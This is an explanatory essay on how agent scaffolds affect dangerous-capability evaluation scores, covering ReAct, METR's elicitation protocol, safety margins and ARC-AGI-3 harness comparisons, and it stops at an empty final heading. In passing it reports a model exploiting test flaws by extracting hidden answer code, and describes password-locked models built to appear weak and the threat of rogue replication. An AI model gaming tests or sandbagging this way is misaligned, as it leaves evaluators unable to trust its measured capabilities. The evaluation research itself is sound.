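# Choosing the Agent Scaffold for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

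## What a scaffold does and what an evaluation asks of it

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent scaffold is the software that puts this ability to work: it gives the model tools such as a command line, runs the commands that the model writes, returns the results and at some point ends the attempt. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, define an agent as a model plus a harness, and they treat "harness" and "scaffold" as near-synonyms. (An "evaluation harness" is something else, a program that hands tasks to an agent and marks the results.)

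Scaffolds matter to AI safety because they can change the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or automate AI research. Most of these evaluations require the model to act, so the evaluator has to put it in a scaffold. The evaluator can search for the scaffold that gets the most out of each model, run every model in one simple scaffold, or copy what a real attacker would use, and these options can lead to different verdicts on the same model.

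### One attempt in a ReAct loop

The simplest scaffold in common use is the ReAct loop, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that at step t has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the running record of the attempt, where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an action. The paper adds "thoughts", pieces of reasoning in plain language, to the ordinary actions. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where the model can use it in later steps.

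*How the agent loop works*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, gives a harmless example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. The scaffold sends the model the task text, a description of the available tools and any standing instructions. In a ReAct loop, the model might first write a thought, such as that it needs to see the failures before changing anything. It then requests a command that runs the tests. This request is only text in an agreed format, so the scaffold runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. Next the model requests the contents of two files, the code and its tests, and the scaffold returns them. In the third round, the model requests an edit to the code and another test run, and all three tests pass. It then writes a closing message without a tool request, which ends the loop.

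Even here, a minor setting could have changed the result. Anthropic points out that a cap of two rounds of tool use would have stopped this attempt before the edit, so the same model would have failed the task.

Safety evaluators often want a more definite ending than a closing message. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents an Inspect scaffold whose loop runs until the model calls a submit tool. If the model stops using tools without submitting, the scaffold sends it a message urging it to continue or submit. The model gets one attempt by default, but an evaluator can allow several. The scaffold then scores each answer and lets the model continue after a wrong one. This makes the test easier, because the model learns that its answer was wrong.

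A longer task runs into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) allowed in a single call. Each call contains the whole record so far, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, acknowledges that the total text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If each of 100 steps adds about 1,000 tokens, the last call contains about 100,000 tokens, and the model reads about 5 million over the whole attempt. Before the record outgrows the window, the scaffold has to cut old messages or replace the record with a summary, which developers call compaction. In Inspect, UK AISI sets compaction to begin by default at 90% of the window. The summary can omit important details. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a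 conversation may disappear, and a hacking agent could similarly lose a password it found in its first few steps.

Yao and colleagues had already found that their model sometimes got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. On one set of factual questions, they cut attempts off after seven steps and fell back on another method. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed their explanation of why ReAct worked. It traced the performance to the close similarity between the test problems and the few worked examples in the prompt, not to the mixing of reasoning with action. That dispute concerned a way of prompting older models, and evaluators still use the loop for serious work. The case study in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* drew on 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks by nine models in ReAct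 loops. In these security exercises, the solver proves a break-in by finding a hidden string.

Barbaste and colleagues find the same seven parts in every scaffold they examined: the loop, the connection to the model (which also assembles the prompt), the tools, context and memory management, permissions, subagent coordination, and a way for users to add features. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a scaffold into six parts, one of which is checking results. The parts can be very small. Mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold, has about 100 lines of code, one tool and no subagents. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, though they had to work from a circulated snapshot of its source.

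### Scaffolds with more parts

A builder can add to the bare loop at almost any point. UK AISI, for instance, suggests a step in which the model criticises its own work before continuing. Triframe, a scaffold from the research organisation METR, extends this idea by using subagents, which are additional runs of a model, each with its own role. METR says that before every action, an adviser works out a strategy, several actors propose possible actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated action. In the login example, one actor might propose running the tests and another might propose editing the code straight away, and the raters could reject the premature edit. Each action takes several model calls, where ReAct makes one. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and now regards it as suited to reasoning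 models in general.

Claude Code and OpenAI's counterpart, Codex, are off-the-shelf scaffolds, which anyone can download or buy. Their makers designed them for a programmer who watches the work and can interrupt it. Neither uses voting to choose each action. Codex is a simple loop, close to ReAct, that ends when the model writes a message to the user. It adds a planning tool, a more sophisticated file editor, automatic compaction, and a good deal of text that the user didn't type, including which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. Both products give the model much longer prompts than ReAct or Triframe do, with advice such as keeping a to-do list on long tasks.

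Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents from it. Anthropic recommends them for side tasks that would fill the main conversation with search results or file contents. Each subagent has its own context window, instructions and set of tools, and returns only a summary. One built-in subagent, Explore, can search and read a codebase but cannot edit it. Using subagents makes the main context fill more slowly, but the main agent receives only the summary of what they read.

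These features need not raise a score. In its own comparison, METR found neither Codex nor Claude Code clearly better than its default scaffolds for the two models it tried. The same product can also give different models different scaffolds. Codex comes with different instructions for different models, so an evaluator who swaps one model for another may change the prompt as well. Claude Code used to include a to-do list as a standard feature, but Anthropic now provides the list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because it says newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Two models tested "in Claude Code" may therefore have had different tools, unless the evaluator checked the version and the settings.

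### What the score is for

A dangerous-capability evaluation informs a decision. Someone, usually the developer or a government body, sets a threshold at which the model's capability poses enough risk to call for a response. The evaluator measures the model and compares the score with the threshold. If the score is too high, the developer may hold back the release, restrict access or strengthen the safeguards. Because a low score can justify going ahead, an underestimate is dangerous in a way that a poor result on an ordinary benchmark is not.

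One widely used score is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to each agent's successes and failures. If p(t) is the fitted probability that the agent succeeds at a task of human length t, the horizon is the t at which p(t) = 1/2. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's current suite has 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering. Several engineers attempt each task, and its length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks, there were too few successes, so an expert's estimate is used instead. The horizon does not depend on how long the AI takes, so a two-hour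 horizon does not mean that the agent can work for two hours.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, shows how such a number informs a decision. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors. The judgement covered two threats, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR also considered whether the model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting had changed in ways that mattered for risk. Still, a much longer horizon would have made the conclusion harder to defend, and the horizon depends partly on the scaffold.

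Capability elicitation is the work done after training to make a model show what it can do. The techniques in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can also be used. However much of this an evaluator does, more or better elicitation might have produced a higher score. The difference between that score and the one the evaluator measured is the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody can try every method. Finding a better method shows only that the gap was at least as large as the resulting improvement. When METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, it found that they did no better than the best public model it had tested, but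 said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

### Three scores for one model

We write S(m, h, b) for the score of model m on a given set of tasks, in scaffold h at token budget b. The token budget is the limit on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. When METR compared its own scaffolds with the two products, it initially allowed Claude Opus 4.5 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. We include the budget because scaffolds use it up at different rates. Triframe makes several calls per action, so it will tend to take fewer actions than ReAct for the same b, and which scaffold scores higher may therefore depend on the budget.

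The choice facing the evaluator is then between three quantities:

- The common-scaffold score is S(m, h₀, b), where h₀ is one scaffold that the evaluator uses unchanged for every model.
- The best-scaffold score is the maximum of S(m, h, b) over all h in H, the set of scaffolds that the evaluator has tried.
- The attacker-matched score is the maximum of S(m, h, b) over all h in A, the set of scaffolds that a specified attacker could obtain or build.

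Leaving measurement error aside, the best-scaffold score by definition cannot be lower than the common-scaffold score if h₀ is among the scaffolds tried. If h₀ is also public, as the ReAct loop is, then it belongs to A, and the attacker-matched score cannot be lower than the common-scaffold score either. The best-scaffold score covers only the scaffolds the evaluator tried. It is at least as high as the attacker-matched score if those include every scaffold within the attacker's reach, but it may be lower if the attacker has one the evaluator never thought of.

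Suppose a model takes the same test of cyberattack skills in three scaffolds, and the threshold is 50%. It scores 30% in the common scaffold, 55% in the best scaffold the evaluator could find, and 42% in the best scaffold available to the attacker the evaluator has in mind. Only the second score is over the threshold, so the choice of scaffold decides whether the developer has to respond or can proceed with the release.

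The 50% threshold presupposes some way of measuring, and whoever set it with a plain loop in mind might have chosen a higher number for an optimised scaffold, so the 55% score is not necessarily more correct than the others. A heavier scaffold can also change what is tested. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which studies agents that select training data, notes that an open task tests whether the agent can discover a method, whereas a heavily scaffolded one tests whether it can execute and adapt a method it was given. A score under detailed guidance is therefore not directly comparable with a score under an open instruction. Both abilities matter for a dangerous capability, because some attackers would already have the method and others would need the model to supply it.

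The 42% figure depends most on a judgement about how capable malicious actors are. UK AISI notes that they differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. An attacker who can use only the plain loop gets 30% out of this model. A well-funded group that can build anything the evaluator built gets at least 55%, and the developer would have to act if the threat were such a group.

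## The case for searching for the best scaffold for each model

Evaluators who search for the best scaffold want to know what a skilled user could get a model to do, and they treat its score in a plain loop as a minimum. In its March 2024 guidelines, METR proposed measuring the capabilities that people could probably reach "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". UK AISI says that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities", and it considers avoiding underestimates a key priority.

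Seven of the twelve companies covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) state in their published policies that they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. The seven are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. This stated aim does not specify how much effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave one company 50% for justifying that its elicitation matches attackers' efforts. The company had listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but had not connected them to what any particular attacker would do.

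### Four arguments for a search

After a release, far more people work with a model than any evaluator employs, and they have no deadline. METR argues that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve, so an evaluator should expect users to try many approaches. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fine-tune it as well as put it in a new scaffold. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. In work for SaferAI, which assesses risks from advanced models, Eli and Joel argue that a risk assessment of an openly released or stolen model should allow for the enhancements that people will add to it over time. The case for searching for the best scaffold assumes that some attackers can build a strong one, though not all can.

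The position also relies on underestimating a dangerous model being worse than overestimating a harmless one. The first error can lead to serious harm, while the second wastes the developer's time and denies some customers access. Let M be the loss from missing a real danger, A the loss from a needless restriction, and p the probability, given the evidence, that the model is dangerous. If a restriction would prevent the harm, restricting the model has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)A < pM, or p > A/(A + M). If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. A low score in a plain loop may not bring the probability below that, because the model might score higher in a better scaffold.

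METR (2024) reasoned similarly in the evaluation protocol that accompanied its guidelines. It recommended very conservative thresholds, partly because a developer can pause and gather more information. METR thought the right response to a worrying score would often be to delay and run a better test, rather than take expensive measures against a risk that might not exist. This would keep A small, as the argument requires.

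A developer who wants to claim that a model cannot do something has a further reason to search for the best scaffold. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a server, but a failure may be due to the model, its tools or a refusal to try. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a test configuration. The developer can therefore claim inability only after a competent attempt to make the model succeed has failed.

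OpenAI made such an attempt in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The ordinary version scored below the "High" thresholds at which OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards. But determined attackers can fine-tune such a model, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, calls studying only the released version a "key flaw". OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, for biological and chemical harm and for cyberattacks, and judged that it still did not reach High.

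METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. For example, it wanted OpenAI to separate refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability, and to plot how scores changed with more test-time compute. It also asked what computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed an attacker would have. OpenAI adopted five of the seven elicitation recommendations. OpenAI was searching over training methods more than scaffolds, but the logic is the same. The limit is also the same, since the finding covers only attackers with the resources that OpenAI specified. METR notes that a biology start-up that did major retraining and published the result would have fallen outside the review.

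The remaining argument is that using a single scaffold can be unfair, because it may suit some models much better than others. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, the ReAct loop. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect; with those counted as failures, the gap was 14 points. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across scaffolds. An evaluator who used only ReAct would have underestimated Opus by much more than GPT-5.5.

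The comparison is imperfect because the ReAct loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Still, it is hard to predict which scaffold will suit which model. Starace found that a design with a separate planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on the harder tasks for the Anthropic models, but not for the models from Google and OpenAI. Preliminary results from METR (2026) point the other way, since Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in the more elaborate Triframe. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and model versions differed, but an evaluator could not have used either one to pick the right scaffold for the other test and would have had to try several.

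### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR's guidelines are still the fullest public description of how to conduct such a search. METR published them with a set of tasks and the protocol for interpreting scores, in a collection it labelled version 0.1 and a "beta".

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation. The model should have had at least some fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and METR wants it to have the best available scaffolding. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR supplied some baseline agents but expected AI companies to have significantly better ones. If there are several scaffolds or fine-tuned versions of the model, the evaluator uses the highest-scoring version. The evaluator can leave some out of the testing if it can justify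 doing so, for instance because they did worse on a relevant benchmark.

Next, the evaluator reads the failed attempts and considers whether more work would be likely to fix them. METR sorts failures into three types:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, and it has little to do with the model's underlying ability. For example, a bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions.
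- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks. For example, an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes.

The evaluator uses the development set to identify the most important causes of failure, changes the scaffold or trains the model to remove them, and runs the tasks again. The evaluator must correct every spurious failure. For other failures, the evaluator can stop after addressing every major type, or the top five causes if new types keep emerging. METR offers no data to support the number five, but without a stopping rule the search could go on indefinitely.

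The evaluator then runs the agent on the test set. Real failures that remain count as failures. For a spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the error and let the agent continue from there, or count the attempt as a success. METR allows the evaluator either to correct tradeoffs like spurious failures or to leave them uncorrected after a reasonable effort to fix them on the development set.

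This choice of remedy can change the score. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 test tasks and refuses to attempt ten others. METR counts refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. The quicker remedy is to count all ten as successes, which gives a score of 50% but assumes that the model would have passed every task it refused. If the evaluator instead removes the refusals and reruns the ten tasks, and the model passes four, the score is 44%.

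METR also recommends several checks. A development score far above the test score suggests overfitting, meaning that the evaluator has adapted the agent to the particular development tasks rather than to tasks of that kind. Excluding or rerunning attempts should raise the score by removing spurious failures, so a significant drop suggests that someone is gaming the evaluation. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the dangerous ability. METR therefore suggests, but does not require, trying the elicitation on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to appear weak unless it sees a password. If the elicitation works, the locked model should score as well as it would without the lock.

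At the end, the evaluator explains why each imperfect test attempt failed, and declares both that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin is large enough. The first declaration means only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce such a gain in that time. Ideally, a second team would later try to beat the score to check whether the first declaration was right.

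METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as described. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but warned that the labour would be considerable and that evaluators who misclassified failures could make the score too high or too low.

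### How the search has worked in practice

In late 2024, UK AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved performance on planning, execution and coding tasks, because it considered strong scaffolding crucial for assessing the upper limits of models' capabilities. Submissions had to run in Inspect. The institute listed existing scaffolds it wanted people to adapt, and it also invited new ideas. Interest exceeded its expectations, so it moved the deadline for proposals from 30 November to 14 December, with finished work due by 15 March 2025. The same programme commissioned new test tasks and expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for each. Besides adding labour, buying from outsiders can show an evaluator that an easy improvement existed, if another team's scaffold does much better than its own.

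Researchers at UK AISI work from a checklist in which they establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report the methods that failed, which saves colleagues from repeating them. The institute concedes that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

METR does not appear to have issued a second edition of its guidelines, and lists none among its updates up to autumn 2026. In September 2024, however, it suggested that the US government's AI safety institute expand its own guidance on elicitation. METR's practice has also changed. By February 2026 it was making most of its time-horizon measurements in ReAct and Triframe, neither of which it had optimised for a particular model family. It occasionally checks whether products such as Claude Code and Codex do better.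 This is a much narrower search than the guidelines describe. It may still be compatible with the declaration that METR knows of no easy improvement, but only for models similar to those on which it has compared these scaffolds.

METR has also had to pay more attention to suspicious successes. The guidelines mention spurious successes, such as a bug that gives a wrong solution a high score, but they allow corrections only under strict conditions, because a developer could lower a score by declaring successes spurious. In June 2026, spurious successes became the main difficulty in testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) now counts such attempts as failures by default, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours,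 and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. If so, an evaluator who selects scaffolds by score and doesn't detect the cheating could choose the one in which the model cheats most. METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities when it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Its progress report of the same month (METR, 2026) combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, information from companies about their internal use of agents, and public information about how AI performs in the real world. METR now gives a single well-elicited score less weight in its conclusions than the 2024 protocol did.

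### No search proves an upper limit

Even a long search leaves part of the elicitation gap unmeasured, as METR concedes in its declaration. More attempts in the same scaffold do not solve this problem. Under METR's protocol, the evaluator repeats the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treats the model as above it. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the results, not for scaffolds that nobody has tried.

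Defenders of the search reply that the evaluator should test again later and add a safety margin, which is an allowance for improvements that may be made after the test. If S is the measured score, d the margin and T the threshold, the model passes only if S + d < T. The size of the margin depends on the decision. A developer that is about to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by strangers. One that keeps the model on its own servers has to allow for its own improvements before the next evaluation and for possible theft. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50%, a ten-point margin would make the attacker-matched score of 42% fail.

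The scoring method in METR's 2024 protocol shows how a margin affects a time horizon. It sorted tasks into levels from 0 to 6, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, and added up the success rates across levels to get L. The horizon in hours was H = 4^L/60. In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on every task at level 0 and on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the next four levels. This gives L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Because L is an exponent, adding a margin of half a level to L doubles the horizon to 3.4 hours, and adding one level quadruples it.

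Nobody has good grounds for choosing the size of the margin. METR (2024) gained only 8 percentage points from its own scaffold work on GPT-4, a gain that was not statistically significant, and it expected substantial headroom to remain. Eli and Joel found the available data insufficient and called for experiments on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. METR did propose one deliberately cautious bound. It thought a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% was unlikely if a model's horizon was below one hour, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. Models including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max have since passed one hour, although METR measured that model on different tasks and with a different formula. For scores above one hour, the 2024 protocol had no mapping from scores to safeguards that METR felt able to defend.

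Repeated testing helps because it shortens the period that the margin has to cover. After evaluating GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication. When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tested it too and found an improvement in line with the trend. The earlier judgement had in effect included a margin for the next model, and the new test was a check on whether that margin was wide enough. An evaluator could likewise retest an old model when a much better scaffold appears.

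This works only while the developer can still restrict the model. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies if a later test reveals a danger. The margin then has to cover everything anyone will ever do with the model, so the case for an extensive search before release is much stronger for open-weight models.

### Inflated scores and needless restrictions

A search can also produce a score that is too high. The best of many noisy results is likely to be partly due to luck, and an evaluator who treats too many failures as spurious gives the model credit for tasks it may be unable to do. Faulty tests can also inflate scores. During the gpt-oss work, an early version of ProtocolQA, a biology test, overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to rerun every model on a corrected version. A developer who acts on an inflated score may delay a harmless model or withhold it from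 people who would have used it well.

The usual reply is that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, so a developer should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed danger. This is persuasive when a false alarm means a few weeks of further testing, which is roughly what METR had in mind, but less so as the response becomes more harmful. If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a needless restriction, the developer should impose the restriction once the probability of danger reaches 1%. If the restriction does ten times as much harm, perhaps because it takes a useful tool away from people who defend computer networks, the threshold rises to about 9%. An evaluator who overstates the probability of danger can then easily cause a restriction that does more harm than good.

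Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason to act on a small probability of danger but not a reason to prefer a search over other forms of caution. A developer could be just as cautious, for much less money, by running a plain ReAct loop and adding a larger margin. A search has the advantage of replacing part of the guess about the margin with a measurement of how far this particular model can improve. It loses that advantage if it inflates its result, because the developer no longer knows how much caution is already built into the score.

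False alarms may also make later warnings less effective. METR's protocol recommends better tests after a model crosses a threshold, but METR recognises that developers may face intense pressure to design the new tests to produce the desired result. A developer who could point to earlier false alarms would find such tests easier to defend. METR therefore proposes that independent experts, and the public where possible, examine the new tests. These reviewers would need to see how the evaluator chose the scaffold and which failures the evaluator counted as successes.

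## The case for one simple scaffold for all models

Running every model in the same simple scaffold lets readers compare scores and attribute differences to the models rather than to the people who tuned the scaffolds. The drawback is that some models would score higher in a different scaffold. The nonprofit ARC Prize takes this approach with ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but ARC Prize's results show how much a scaffold can change a score, and the organisation has had to answer a serious objection to its choice.

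### Comparing models across years

Suppose an evaluator tests an older model m₁ and a newer model m₂, each in the best scaffold the evaluator could find for it. With the token budget fixed, let g(m) be the number of points a model gains by moving from the common scaffold h₀ to its best one. The newer model's lead in best-scaffold scores is then

[S(m₂, h₀) − S(m₁, h₀)] + [g(m₂) − g(m₁)].

The terms with h₀ measure how the models differ in one fixed setting. The terms with g measure how much more the scaffold work helped the newer model, which depends partly on how long the evaluator worked and how good their ideas were. Suppose the older model scores 20% and the newer one 30% in the common scaffold, and tuning adds 5 points to the older model and 25 to the newer one. Their best-scaffold scores are then 25% and 55%. Readers would see a rise of 30 points, although the models are 10 points apart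 in the common scaffold.

This matters most for judgements that rely on a trend, such as METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If METR had tuned its scaffold much more for this model than for its predecessors, an ordinary improvement could have looked like a jump in capability.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes how ARC Prize tries to avoid this by giving every model the same five-sentence system prompt and no tools. The paper calls this using no harness, but a program still has to send each game frame to the model and carry out its reply, so it is a very thin scaffold. The scoring rewards efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *n* actions and the model takes *a*, the level score is the square of *n*/*a*, with *n*/*a* capped at 1.15. A model that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 1%.

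ARC Prize keeps its scaffold simple because a scaffold can contain its builder's knowledge of the games. To demonstrate this, it released one that replays human solutions and scores 100% on all the public games. It also hired researchers to build general scaffolds aimed at three of those games, then tested them on the whole public set. One of these scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to new ones. This example supports a weaker claim, because neither game was among the three targets and the scaffold still helped on one of them.

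ARC Prize wants to measure general intelligence, so it discounts the human insight that went into the scaffold behind the 97.1%. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would count that insight, because an attacker can supply it too, and would take the result as evidence of what the model could do for a skilled user. A common scaffold is therefore better for comparing models than for claiming that a model cannot do something.

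### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score on an unpublished set of games as 62.7% in the "Standard harness" and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter harness".

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes, but it has to select what to record. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations. If the model works out that a door opens only from the left, it has to write this down in the Standard harness or risk having to rediscover it, whereas in the Provider Adapter harness the reasoning behind the discovery is still available.

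The headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full results give a fairer picture:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness adds about 36 points to Astra's score. Astra scores higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The gain did not come from a larger token budget. In games that Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

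ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because models from every provider use the same interface, which contains all the information they need to win. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score instead measures how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

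News coverage soon mixed up scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch page led with Astra's 99.9%, and many reports compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made the same comparison. The apparent gain was 92.1 points, but the two models differ by 54.9 points in the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points came mostly from changing Astra's harness.

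Strong scaffolds can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source scaffold, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher score is self-reported and presumably comes from the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private. If it is right, Opus 5 and Astra are almost level in strong scaffolds but more than 30 points apart in the Standard harness. Evaluators would need the common-scaffold scores to judge which model is better at learning a new game unaided, though they would learn more from the high scores if they were worried about what either model could do for a skilled user.

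### Repeating the test and meeting a deadline

A public scaffold lets other people check the result. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, its settings for each model, replays of the games and instructions for running the harness. Anyone who doubts a score can at least repeat the test on the public games, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps its scaffold private.

The check is only partial, because outsiders cannot run the private games and few could afford to. Each Astra run cost about $17,000 to $50,000, above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize also bases each score on a single run. Researchers at Princeton University warn in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that one run can significantly overestimate or underestimate an agent's performance, and they ran each task five times in their own work. Using the same scaffold for every model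 does not address this problem. Variation between runs may help explain why Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as it did with low reasoning.

A ready-made scaffold also suits an evaluator who gets a model only shortly before its release. An outside evaluator may have much less than the month that METR hoped its full search would take. With a common scaffold, the evaluator can write and debug the software before the model arrives, and then spend the access period running tasks and reading transcripts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly suggests that automated benchmarks in general may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

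Unequal access would also distort a search for better scaffolds. If one developer gives the evaluator six weeks with its model and another gives one week, the evaluator will probably find more improvements for the first developer's model. That model may then look more dangerous partly because its developer was more cooperative. A common scaffold avoids penalising that developer, as long as the evaluator has time to run the same tasks on both models.

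### How much scaffolding newer models need

If models are learning to do what scaffolds used to do for them, a simple scaffold should miss less of their capability each year. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from scaffold research will end up inside the models. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. Researchers outside OpenAI first used it with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Anthropic's decision to drop the to-do list from Claude Code for newer models fits the same pattern.

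Benchmark scores offer some support for using one simple scaffold. In March 2026, the best model on ARC Prize's official leaderboard scored 0.50%. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% with much the same minimal interface, so most of that improvement cannot be due to a better scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results from a public leaderboard of AI agents, expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, though they consider the possibility that stronger models will build their own tools as they need them. Their data cover too short a period to settle the question.

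Astra's results suggest that the two sides may be talking about different parts of a scaffold. The Provider Adapter harness gives the model no strategy for the games, only a better memory of its earlier reasoning and actions, yet it added 36 points at maximum effort. An evaluator who leaves out planners and groups of subagents can therefore still badly underestimate a model by handling its context poorly. A good common scaffold would keep strategy simple and carefully preserve the model's reasoning and actions throughout the attempt.

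### The LessWrong dispute over METR's scaffolds

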